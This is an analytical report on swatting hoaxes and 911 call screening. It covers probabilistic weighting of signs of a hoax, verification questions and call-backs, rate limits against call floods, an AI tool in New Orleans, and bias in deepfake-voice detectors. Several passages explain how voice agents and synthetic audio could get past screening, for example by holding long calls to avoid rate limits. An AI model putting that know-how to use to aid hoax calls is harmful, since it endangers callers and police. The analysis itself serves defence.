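strength of a sign = share of hoaxes that show it ÷ share of genuine reports that show it

If 60 per cent of false shooting reports and 5 per cent of genuine ones came in on a non-emergency line, the strength of that sign would be 60 divided by 5, or 12, and it would be well worth noting. If 30 per cent of both kinds of caller sounded calm, the strength would be 1, and calmness would not help distinguish them. If all hoaxers switched to software that sounded terrified, a calm voice would become a reason to believe the caller.

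Call takers can multiply the strengths of several signs of a hoax only if the signs are independent. Calling from an internet (VoIP) number and calling a non-emergency line are largely the same piece of evidence, because some VoIP services cannot dial 911. A call taker who counted them separately would be too sure that the call was a hoax.

### What questions can reveal

CISA's *Managing Swatting in Your Center* (2024) suggests asking suspect callers for their full name and location, why they did not dial 911, and why there is no noise in the background. The question about noise is probably the least useful, since a hoaxer can play a recording and a genuine caller's phone may filter the noise out. The question about 911 is better because an honest caller usually has a simple answer, for example that the emergency is in another town.

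CISA also recommends repeating questions to see whether the answers change. This should work well against a caller who is improvising, but less well against a voice agent, because a language model can refer back to everything it has said during the call. CISA warns that some hoaxers begin with a large amount of information, as if reading from a script, but a voice agent could just as easily reveal the story a little at a time.

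Call-takers can test a caller by asking for details of the place that are hard to find online. The MEL Safety Institute's police bulletin *Swatting* (2025) suggests asking about the colour of the house, or the type and colour of the vehicles there. It warns that hoaxers may describe buildings from online pictures, which can be wrong. A voice agent that relied on the same pictures would make the same mistakes. The Public Safety Threat Alliance also recommends pressing for very fine physical details, which a distant caller with old information is likely to get wrong.

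A call taker can catch a wrong answer only by knowing the right one or reaching someone who does. "I don't know" is weak evidence that a report is false, since a pupil hiding in a cupboard may not know which cars are outside. A confident mistake is stronger evidence, such as claiming to be on the third floor of a school that has only two.

The questions don't have to delay help, because the dispatcher can send a crew after the first few answers while the call taker asks the rest. The National 911 Program's *Public Safety Information on "SWATTING"* (2015) advises keeping the caller on the line during the response, if possible, and comparing new answers with earlier ones. Doing this is harder when the lines are full, or in a centre where the same person answers calls and sends crews.

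### Checking the story with somebody else

The simplest outside check is to call back the number on the screen. If the hoaxer spoofed the number, its real owner may answer and know nothing about the call. But if the hoaxer controls it, the hoaxer or a voice agent can answer and repeat the story. The Public Safety Threat Alliance also considers call-backs ineffective against internet numbers because these numbers are not tied to a physical line and so do not show where the caller is.

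A call-back may go unanswered whether the report is false or real. In a scenario from APCO's *Swatting: A Deadly Trend*, nobody answers at the number the caller gave, and officers find the people at the address asleep and unharmed. But somebody hiding from a gunman might not answer either.

It is often more useful to phone the location of the reported emergency. The MEL Safety Institute recommends trying a landline or another number from the address's call history, unless officers need to act immediately. The centre should take the number from its own records, because a hoaxer could give an accomplice's number.

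This check is riskier at a private house, where the person who says all is well could be the attacker or a hostage under threat. CISA advises centres to agree a code word with likely targets, store it in the dispatch system and change it regularly. A hoaxer who cloned a target's voice would still have to find out the word.

A school is easier to check because many people there would notice gunfire. The Public Safety Threat Alliance recommends that centres set up direct contacts with school administrators and company security managers in advance. A calm answer from the school office is good evidence of a hoax, but staff there may not have noticed a shooting that is far from the office or has only just begun.

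School staff may also be able to check security cameras, but an empty corridor is difficult to interpret because corridors should be empty during a lockdown whether or not there is a gunman. Pictures from strangers are even less reliable. The MEL Safety Institute reports that some hoaxers have posted false images and videos on social media to support their story.

An alert can also prompt other people to make misleading calls. Anyone who phoned 911 after reading Villanova's alert could have sincerely reported a gunman without having seen or heard one. Ten callers repeating the same alert add no evidence to the call that caused it. A call taker who asked each caller how they knew could separate people who had heard shots from people who had read a text message.

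Other centres may have the most useful information, because hoaxes often come in clusters. The New Mexico Public Education Department's *Characteristics of Swatting Calls* (2024) tells schools to report the details immediately to a fusion centre, which shares information about threats between agencies. According to a search warrant cited in WTKR's *Virginia Beach Police warns of rise in 'dangerous' swatting hoax calls*, the phone number used in a hoax against one family appeared in 45 calls in 20 states. If the first centres had shared that number quickly, the later ones could have recognised it.

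Some systems for sharing such information already exist. The Committee for Safe and Secure Elections, a US group that helps police and election officials prepare for threats, describes the FBI's Virtual Command Center as a clearinghouse for suspected hoaxes. The FBI also created a national swatting database in 2023, but the MEL Safety Institute notes that reporting to it is voluntary. That may help explain why most respondents to the APCO survey still wanted a national database. Even if a voice agent reworded its story for every call, centres could match any phone number a hoaxer reused.

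### Sending police while the report is in doubt

Jeremy DeMar of Intrado, which sells 911 technology, writes in Contact Center Pipeline (2026) that the safest response to a suspicious call is often to send a crew and tell it about the doubts. The police can then set off as quickly as for any other report and decide on the way how to approach. DeMar also wants call takers to alert a supervisor when something seems wrong.

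Officers who know that a report is in doubt can stop short of the address, watch it, phone the people inside or talk to a neighbour. Police in Texas did much of this in July 2023 after Filion claimed to have killed a federal officer's mother, and nobody was hurt. Such caution matters even if no officer would have fired. The MEL Safety Institute cites a man who died of a heart attack in 2020 when police came to his home on a false report.

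Waiting can also be a mistake. The institute recommends a training exercise in which officers go to a reported shooting, find no activity, and discuss whether to enter immediately to save lives or first try to contact the people inside. The bulletin does not give a fixed rule, which is sensible, because a house may be as quiet after a real shooting as after a hoax, and someone inside may be bleeding.

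A note in the dispatch system can warn officers before they arrive. CISA's 2024 guidance for election workers and police describes flagging an address with a note about the risk of swatting and a request that responding officers call a given number before they arrive. The Center for Internet Security's *Election Security Spotlight* describes registries where people at high risk can list their addresses. If somebody reports an emergency at a listed address, responders learn that the report may be false and that they should proceed with caution.

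These flags help only people who expect to be targeted. The gaming company employee whose address a hoaxer used in February 2026 had been swatted before and could have registered, but Andrew Finch, whom police killed in Wichita, had no reason to. A flag should never slow the police down, since an election official at risk of swatting may also be at risk of a real attack. The Committee for Safe and Secure Elections' *Swatting in Elections* advises police and election offices to agree in advance on how to verify a report and respond in proportion, then to practise together.

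### One shooting report, minute by minute

Suppose a police department's non-emergency line gets a call from an internet number at 10 a.m. on a school day. The caller says they are inside a school and have heard shots. Before considering any evidence about this call, the department believes that half of such reports are genuine. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Time | New evidence | Share of hoaxes with this evidence | Share of genuine reports with this evidence | Chance that the report is genuine |
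|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | – | – | 50% |
| Call arrives | Internet number on a non-emergency line | 60% | 5% | 7.7% |
| 2 minutes | Nobody else has called | 90% | 30% | 2.7% |
| 3 minutes | School office answers and has heard nothing | 95% | 20% | 0.6% |

Each step multiplies the odds that the report is genuine by the genuine share and divides them by the hoax share. The first piece of evidence lowers the odds from 1:1 to 1:12, a 7.7 per cent chance that the report is genuine. The table treats the internet number and the non-emergency line as one piece of evidence because they so often occur together.

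The police have two decisions to make, each with its own threshold. The first is whether to send anyone. If a wasted trip by one patrol car does a thousandth of the harm of ignoring a real shooting, they should send a car whenever the chance that the call is real is above about 0.1 per cent. The chance never falls that low here, so officers should check the school in person, even after the office has said that all is well.

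The second decision is whether officers should go straight in with guns drawn or speak to staff at the door first. Suppose that going straight in during a hoax does a twentieth of the harm that stopping to talk would do during a real shooting. Going straight in is then the better choice if the chance of a real shooting is above about 4.8 per cent. The chance is above this threshold when the call arrives, so the officers should set off prepared to go straight in. Two minutes later, it is below the threshold. The officers are probably still driving, and the dispatcher can tell them that nobody else has called and that staff will meet them at the entrance.

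If the office did not answer, the chance that the report was genuine would rise from 2.7 to 31 per cent, and the officers should go straight in. This uses the same figures, which imply that 5 per cent of hoaxes and 80 per cent of genuine reports would fail to produce a reassuring answer. An unanswered school phone at 3 a.m. would barely change the chance, because the office would normally be empty.

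This calculation probably understates the chance that the call is genuine, because the last two pieces of evidence are not fully independent. If a shooting had just begun in a distant building, there might be no other callers and the office might have heard nothing. The true chance would be somewhat above 0.6 per cent. None of the evidence depends on how the caller sounds, so a perfect synthetic voice would not change the result.

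### Procedures and training

Many centres have no written procedure for a call like this. In June 2026 APCO and the Public Safety Threat Alliance recommended that every centre adopt one covering what to ask, how to verify the answers, when to tell a supervisor and how to coordinate with the crews. They warned that without one, the response may depend on the experience of whoever is on duty.

The report also recommends training call takers and supervisors with realistic scenarios that include spoofed numbers, internet phone services, synthetic audio and personal details found online. It recommends that centres keep lists of trusted contacts, improve their call-handling tools and record hoaxes in a standard way. APCO International's one-page guide, *What Public Safety Telecommunicators (PSTs) Need to Know About Swatting*, summarises the advice for call takers. Its instruction to follow their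 centre's procedures is of little use to call takers whose centre has no procedures.

The only reported effect of training is on confidence. Respondents whose centres trained staff on swatting felt more confident about spotting inconsistencies and raising concerns, though confident call takers are not necessarily accurate. The report calls the relationship between training and confidence direct, but according to its method section, the survey was not designed to show cause and effect. Centres that offer the training may also have more staff or more experience with hoaxes.

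A better test would give trained and untrained call takers the same mixture of staged hoaxes and re-enacted genuine calls. Researchers would count the hoaxes each group recognised and the genuine calls each group doubted. Training that merely made call takers more suspicious would lead them to recognise more hoaxes but also to doubt more genuine calls.

### Sorting calls when the lines are full

During a flood of calls, a centre may not have time for any of these questions. In their 2016 study, Guri and colleagues considered several ways to reduce the load and simulated two of them. In the first, each mobile phone would detect frequent emergency calls and block further ones. The second was a priority queue, in which callers with more reliable identification, such as a valid SIM card, would reach a call taker first.

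The limit inside the phone worked best, because the blocked calls never reached the network and so occupied no lines. The researchers did not publish figures for how many more genuine callers got through. The limit would have to run in a part of the phone that malicious software could not alter, so phone makers would have to build it in.

Such a limit would be much better at stopping short calls than long ones. Suppose each phone were limited to five 911 calls in ten minutes. Five six-second calls would occupy a line for only 30 seconds, so 6,000 phones would occupy about 300 lines on average, fewer than the 775 call taker positions in the North Carolina simulation. But a phone that kept each call going for three minutes would make only about three calls in ten minutes and never reach the limit. Voice agents that can hold a convincing conversation could therefore defeat the most effective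 defence in the study. They can also call through internet accounts without using a mobile phone, so the phone company would have to apply the limit instead.

The researchers found that priority queues work only if there are enough lines to hold waiting callers. Most centres had few spare lines, so even a caller with a trustworthy number could get a busy tone.

The researchers discussed other measures without simulating them, including silence detection, which blocks calls with no sound. It might have stopped some of the calls in Central Texas in August 2024, many of which were silent, but it would not stop a recording or a voice agent. It also delays genuine calls while the system listens, and it could block people in danger who cannot speak.

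An emergency service could test whether a caller is human by asking them to press certain keys or solve a small puzzle. This would stop a simple recording, but a voice agent that understood the instruction might pass, and a badly hurt caller might fail. The calls would still use network capacity during the test.

Blocking repeat numbers would work best against one person with one phone, such as the man accused of calling Colorado Springs more than 280 times in a day. It would do little against phones that change their identifiers with each call. It would also stop the owner of a blocked phone from getting help in a real emergency. According to Guri and colleagues, both blocking and tests of human presence would require changes to FCC rules.

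As a last resort, a network could switch off service in the area the calls were coming from, which would also cut off every genuine caller there. Police could look for the phones instead, but the researchers cite estimates that finding one takes 30 minutes to 30 hours. They calculated that North Carolina would need more than a week to collect most of 6,000 phones.

### When software answers first

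Centres can also reduce the load by letting software answer some of the calls. Only 4 per cent of centres in the 2025 survey by Carbyne and NENA used automated screening tools, according to Police1.

New Orleans has used such a tool since autumn 2023. It became national news in August 2026 after a Louisiana newspaper reported that AI would answer the city's 911 calls instead of a human. The New York Post, Fox and Newsweek ran similar stories before the newspaper corrected its own, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026).

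The Orleans Parish Communication District, which runs the centre, explains how the tool works in *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026). The tool answers only when every call taker is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a car crash already reported and known to responders. It gives the location of the crash and asks whether the caller is phoning about it. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a human. If the caller says yes, the tool says that the centre knows about the crash and asks anyone who was involved or has more information to stay on the line. Others may hang up. The system records every call.

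This is a fairly safe job for software, because help is already on its way and the tool sends the caller to a person if there is any doubt. The main danger is a second emergency nearby. A 200-metre radius covers about 12.6 hectares, enough for several city blocks, and a shaken driver might say yes about the wrong crash. The district says its compliance team audits the tool heavily and calls it "an extremely positive use of the technology". Its statement gives no figures for errors, time saved or calls diverted.

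The tool would not filter out a swatting call, because a caller reporting a shooting goes to a human. It helps only by leaving call takers more time for other calls. Using the same method for shootings would be a mistake, because additional witnesses are some of the best evidence that a shooting is real. If software told these witnesses they could hang up, the call taker might not hear what they had seen until it was too late to help the officers.

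Elsewhere, the Independent Tribune's *Emergency assistance* reports that AI seldom answers 911 calls and more often helps dispatchers in short-staffed centres. The most advanced systems can talk to callers, and in some cases they handle non-emergency calls while listening for signs of a real emergency. Many swatters call these non-emergency lines. Such a system could handle hundreds of routine enquiries at once, which would help greatly during a flood of trivial calls. But a voice agent's false report of a shooting would still go to a person, as it should.

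The software could still save the call taker some work by passing on the number, the line and the caller's first answers. It could also check whether another centre had reported the same number that day. DeMar suggests a similar role for AI during emergency calls, pointing out anomalies and suggesting questions. He adds that public safety leaders do not want it to decide alone whether a call is legitimate.

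## How screening can turn away genuine callers

Software that only advises a call taker can still delay help. A call taker warned that a voice may be synthetic might ask more questions, leave the caller on hold or hang up. The warning's reliability depends on the detector's error rates and on the share of incoming calls that are synthetic.

### What a flag is worth

Let *b* be the share of all calls that use a synthetic voice, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* its false alarm rate. Then:

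share of flagged calls that are synthetic = *bs* ÷ (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose one call in 10,000 is synthetic, and a sensitive detector flags 95 per cent of synthetic calls and 5 per cent of human ones. In a million calls, it catches 95 of the 100 synthetic voices but also flags 49,995 human ones, so only about 0.2 per cent of the flagged calls are synthetic. A stricter detector that flags 80 per cent of synthetic calls and 0.1 per cent of human ones flags far fewer human callers, but they still make up about 93 per cent of the calls it flags.

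| Share of calls that are synthetic | Flags that are right, sensitive detector | Flags that are right, strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 7% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 89% |
| 1 in 2, as in a flood | 95% | 99.9% |

These inputs are illustrative, but they show that the same detector can be nearly useless on an ordinary day and nearly always right during a surge of false reports.

One synthetic voice in 10,000 calls is probably too high a rate for an ordinary day. Respondents to the APCO survey reported perhaps 262 AI-generated voices in a year. If the 766 respondents came from different centres of average size, those centres took about 32 million 911 calls that year, or about 124,000 for each reported AI voice. At that rate, the sensitive detector would flag about 6,500 human callers for each synthetic voice it caught. The estimate is very rough because nobody knows how many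 synthetic voices the call takers missed.

Some calls correctly flagged as synthetic will be automatic calls from watches and cars, so the share of flagged calls that are hoaxes is lower than the table suggests.

### When delay does less harm than answering

Let *h* be the chance that a flagged call is a hoax, *D* the harm done by delaying or refusing a genuine call, and *W* the harm done by answering a hoax. Delaying or refusing flagged calls does less harm on average when *hW* is greater than (1 − *h*)*D*, or equivalently when:

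*h* ÷ (1 − *h*) > *D* ÷ *W*

The left side is the odds that the call is a hoax. When call takers are free, *W* is small, because answering a hoax takes a few minutes and nobody has to believe it. *D* depends on what the centre does with the call.

The next table assumes that refusing a genuine call does 10,000 times as much harm, on average, as wasting those few minutes, and that making the caller wait does 100 times as much. Extra questions do a genuine caller very little harm if a crew is already on its way, so the table assumes they do a hundredth of the harm of letting a hoaxer go unquestioned. These ratios are invented. The table applies them to both detectors and treats every synthetic voice as a hoax, which favours screening.

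| Response to a flagged call | Odds of a hoax needed | Ordinary day, sensitive (1 to 526) | Ordinary day, strict (1 to 12.5) | Flood, sensitive (19 to 1) | Flood, strict (800 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse it | 10,000 to 1 | No | No | No | No |
| Make it wait | 100 to 1 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ask extra questions | 1 to 100 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On an ordinary day, a flag from the sensitive detector does not justify even asking the caller extra questions. The detector would flag almost 11 million human callers across the 216.3 million calls the FCC counted in 2023. Thirty seconds of extra questions for each would take about 90,000 hours of call takers' time. The ratios change when the lines are full, because answering a hoax may then keep a genuine caller from getting through.

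### Whose voices detectors misjudge

An average false alarm rate does not show that some genuine callers may be far more likely than others to be flagged as synthetic. In *FairSSD*, Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues (2024) tested six detectors on genuine speech from different groups. On a standard collection, the detectors' equal error rates averaged 5.3 per cent. When the researchers replaced the genuine clips with 21,855 clips of stuttered speech, the average rose to 36.3 per cent. At thresholds fixed in advance, the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 71 to 87 per cent of the stuttered clips, depending on the threshold.

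Stuttering probably does not explain the whole increase. The stuttered clips came from podcasts, while the detectors were trained on recordings of people reading aloud, and the study did not compare the clips with fluent speech from similar podcasts. One detector also flagged every fluent recording in the tests of gender and age. Still, the lowest rate for stuttered speech was 25 per cent, from the best detector at its most favourable threshold.

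Accents also made a large difference. One detector flagged genuine speech from South Asian women in their twenties 52 percentage points more often than speech from Canadian women of the same age. It flagged Australian women 40 points more often than Canadian women, yet among men, it flagged Australians least often. A centre therefore can't assume that a detector that is fair to one group will be fair to another. Most of the detectors also made more mistakes with teenagers and people in their sixties. The study included no younger children, so it does not show how often a detector would flag them.

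The evidence on gender is mixed. *Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that one detector wrongly flagged 36 per cent of men's genuine speech and 28 per cent of women's, while the most accurate one flagged about 10 and 11 per cent. *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026) cites research in which separate thresholds for men and women reduced the gap in false alarms by 54 to 75 per cent. On a live call, software would have to guess the caller's gender before choosing a threshold, and a wrong guess could add another error.

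Other results are more reassuring. *SCDF* (2025) compared detectors across several languages and found no significant difference in how they scored genuine speech. In *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues tested a commercial detector from Resemble AI, where most of them work. It classified 98.3 per cent of 10,240 clips correctly, and its accuracy differed by no more than 2 percentage points between men and women, younger and older speakers, or the eastern and western United States.

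That study does not settle the matter for emergency calls. All the speakers were native speakers of US English aged 20 to 55, reading prepared sentences. The study also compared groups using real and cloned speech combined, which can hide a difference in false alarms. The detector caught almost all the clones, so nearly all its mistakes were false alarms, and it wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of genuine speech. Its accuracy was 98.7 per cent for speakers from the east and 97.7 per cent for those from the west. If it caught clones equally well in both regions, it wrongly flagged about 2 per cent of genuine eastern speech and 4 per cent of genuine western speech.

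### Distress, silence and illness

Emergency callers often change tone within a sentence. In *Too Emotional to Be Fake?*, Chen and Koppisetti (2026) tested seven detectors on speech that kept the same emotion and speech that changed emotion. In one collection of conversations, the change raised the false alarm rate on real speech by up to 24.4 percentage points. Two detectors reacted strongly when a real speaker became more agitated, as a caller might on seeing an intruder.

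The result was inconsistent. Most of the detectors did worse than guessing on that collection even before the comparison. In a controlled test with the same speakers and sentences, the two detectors that had reacted strongly to agitation rated real speech as slightly more genuine when the emotion changed. The research shows that distress can cause detector errors, but not how much it would raise false alarms on 911 calls.

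Screening may also mistake callers who say little for fakes. According to *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026), one detector often treats unusually clean silence as a sign of a fake, and another reacts to words that start or stop abruptly. Somebody hiding in a quiet cupboard and whispering one word at a time could produce both. Natural breaths often count as evidence of a real person, but distorted or abrupt breaths count against the speaker, which could affect someone having an asthma attack.

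Illness can also change how a person speaks. *HCFD* (2026), a study of fake speech in health care, warns that such changes can cause detectors trained on healthy voices to fail. A caller whose speech is slurred after a stroke needs help quickly and may sound unlike anyone in the training data.

Sometimes the phone may cause the error. In *What Counts as Real?*, Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues (2026) used software to make real voices sound breathier or creakier without changing the speaker or the words. One detector labelled 34 per cent of the altered real clips (683 of 2,000) as synthetic, compared with 5 per cent of unaltered ones. Its training data included altered voices, so adding such examples was not enough to solve the problem. A phone's noise removal works differently, but Zhu and colleagues found a similar weakness with speech-enhancement software.

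Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025) conclude in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* that nobody should rely on detection alone for high-stakes decisions. They found that conversational speech was consistently harder to judge, and new combinations of phones, networks and voice generators appear faster than developers can collect examples. One round of testing is therefore unlikely to establish that a detector is safe for every kind of caller.

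### Callers who use a machine or another person to speak

Better detectors would not help callers who speak through a device, or whose phone translates their words and reads them aloud, because the voice on the line really is synthetic. Roth reports that Fairfax County is adding live translation to its own centre, which avoids this problem because the centre knows its own software is producing the voice.

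Relay services let deaf people and people with speech disabilities make calls, often through an assistant who speaks for them. The assistant's voice is human, but the call may resemble one from a voice agent because the assistant may pause before each answer and describe a frightening event calmly. A call taker who knows that the call comes through a relay service can allow for this. Screening software would need the same information before it classified the call.

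The FCC requires relay services to handle 911 calls. It also requires mobile carriers to support texts to 911, partly because a voice call may be "dangerous, impractical, or impossible". In a 2025 proposal, the FCC said people with disabilities depend on text, photographs, video and data for full and equal access to emergency services. A centre that treated a human voice as proof of good faith would disadvantage all these callers.

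Software that sorts calls by what people say can also fail by misrecognizing their words. Yadav and colleagues cite research that found speech recognition less accurate for some groups, defined by gender, age, race, accent or speech impairment. The danger depends on what the software does when it can't reliably recognize what a caller said. The New Orleans tool sends the caller to a person unless it recognizes a "yes", so most recognition failures delay callers rather than prevent them from getting help.

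### When a call taker does not believe the caller

People can die when a call taker doubts a genuine caller, even when no software is involved. In Detroit in February 2006, five-year-old Robert Turner called 911 because his mother had collapsed. The call taker thought he was playing and sent nobody. Robert called again about three hours later, and his mother was dead when police arrived. A jury later convicted the call taker of wilful neglect of duty.

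One case cannot show how often this happens, and there seems to be no public count of genuine callers whom call takers disbelieved. Such a count would be hard to make because a centre that sends nobody may never learn that the report was true, whereas it can identify a hoax when a crew finds nothing.

Children are especially likely to be mistaken for hoaxers, because many nuisance calls come from children. Public safety groups told the FCC that most of the phones without service used for nuisance calls were old handsets, often ones parents had given to children as toys. In Tennessee, one child's calls in a single night nearly stopped a centre from receiving real emergency calls. But an old handset may be the only phone a child can reach when a parent collapses.

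Guri and colleagues warn that a filter for silent calls would also not suit deaf callers. If an infected phone is blocked, its owner may not know about the infection until a real call for help fails. A caller who hears a busy tone may get through on the next attempt, but a block stops every attempt until somebody removes it.

### The dispute over phones without service

In 2015, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considered turning away a whole class of callers when it proposed ending the requirement to connect 911 calls from phones without service. The table shows the figures that officials and public safety groups reported, along with the odds against a call being a real emergency.

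| Place and period | Genuine share of calls from phones without service | Odds against |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of four states, late 2006 | Under 1% to 3.5% | 28 to 1, up to more than 99 to 1 |
| Tennessee, three months in 2008 | Under 2% | At least 52 to 1 |
| North Carolina, one month in 2008 | About 9% | 10 to 1 |
| Montgomery County, Maryland, one month in 2008 | 30% | 2 to 1 |
| Sonoma County, California, 2011–13 | About 8%, including reports of crimes | 11 to 1 |

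The places may have defined a genuine call differently, and many of the other calls were accidents rather than hoaxes. Even so, none of these odds is close to the 10,000 to 1 needed to justify refusing a call in the earlier example.

Ending the duty with six months' notice would give people time to get a working phone, unlike refusing a call without warning. The FCC argued that getting one had become much easier. The effective monthly cost of mobile service had fallen by more than 40 per cent since 1997, and 76.4 million Americans had prepaid plans in 2012. NENA said that most charities and domestic violence groups had stopped giving out phones without service. The FCC also expected many old handsets to lose access to 911 anyway as carriers closed their older networks.

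Opponents replied that people had come to rely on these phones. California said calls from them had saved many lives, and Vermont questioned whether cheap service was available. The FCC itself asked how many poor, elderly and other vulnerable people still depended on them.

Notice would not help people who don't know that their phone appears to have no service. The public safety groups said this can happen when a phone has just been switched on, is leaving a tunnel or has picked up another carrier's signal. Foreign visitors can have the same problem, as can prepaid customers whose minutes have run out. A strict ban could therefore cut off paying customers during an emergency. The FCC asked whether carriers could protect such calls and whether people who had missed a payment should keep access to 911 for a time.

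Blocking particular phones would affect far fewer people than a ban. Between October 2007 and May 2008, California's centres identified 266 repeat callers who had made more than 77,000 calls, or about 290 each, mainly from phones without service. The FCC had already said in 2002 that carriers could block a phone at a centre's request if they followed state and local procedures. Public safety groups complained that carriers cited technical and legal problems and refused.

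The state figures also give only the share of calls from phones without service that were false, not the share of all hoaxes that came from such phones. Banning calls from these phones would not stop swatters who call through internet services, and a voice agent does not need an old handset. The case for ending the duty therefore rests mainly on nuisance calls.

The duty was still in force in September 2026. It keeps the line open for the minority of callers who have a real emergency, but it also means centres must answer everyone else.

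### The case for filtering during a flood

One argument for filtering is that genuine callers also fail to get through when a centre without a filter is attacked. In a national simulation by Guri and colleagues, about 0.1 per cent of callers gave up on reaching 911 under normal conditions, 14 per cent during an attack by 100,000 phones, and 67 per cent during an attack by 800,000.

To see how much a filter might help, suppose that the invented centre, with ten lines and 100 genuine calls an hour, uses software that listens to each caller before the call takes up a line and refuses every call it flags. All the hoaxes use synthetic voices and last three minutes. The table gives the share of genuine calls lost to busy tones or false alarms, before anyone redials.

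| Hoax calls per hour | No filter | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 5.1% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 14% | 5.2% | 0.9% |
| 400 | 60% | 5.6% | 9.3% |

In a flood of hoax calls, even refusing calls can help more genuine callers than it harms. This differs from the earlier decision table because answering a hoax now takes up a few minutes of a call taker's time and may also leave somebody whose house is on fire with a busy tone. The sensitive detector is best in the heaviest flood because it removes more of the hoaxes, but it does more harm than good below about 60 hoax calls an hour.

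The centre could usually do better by answering flagged calls last instead of refusing them. With 100 hoax calls an hour, it has enough call takers to answer every call eventually, if it can keep callers on hold. With 400 hoax calls an hour, the sensitive detector would leave nearly six lines free on average, enough to answer about three in ten of the flagged calls. The genuine callers among them would have some chance of getting through.

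The table's figures are based on two assumptions that favor the filter: that the detector works as well on phone calls as its error rates suggest, and that the attacker uses only synthetic speech. A recording of a real person could get past the filter. Screening a call also takes several seconds and requires spare lines in the network.

Screening errors may also shut out the same people repeatedly. If busy tones came at random, a caller with a 60 per cent chance of getting one on each call would have only about an 8 per cent chance of getting five in a row. But a detector that mistakes someone's stutter or accent for synthetic speech may do so on every call, so redialling might never help. A centre that refused flagged calls would therefore need to give these callers another way to reach a person.

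The centre would also have to know when to switch the filter on and off. If staff switched it on too late, genuine callers would get busy tones. But if they left the sensitive filter running after the flood of false calls had ended, it would turn away about 30 times as many genuine callers as busy lines normally do.
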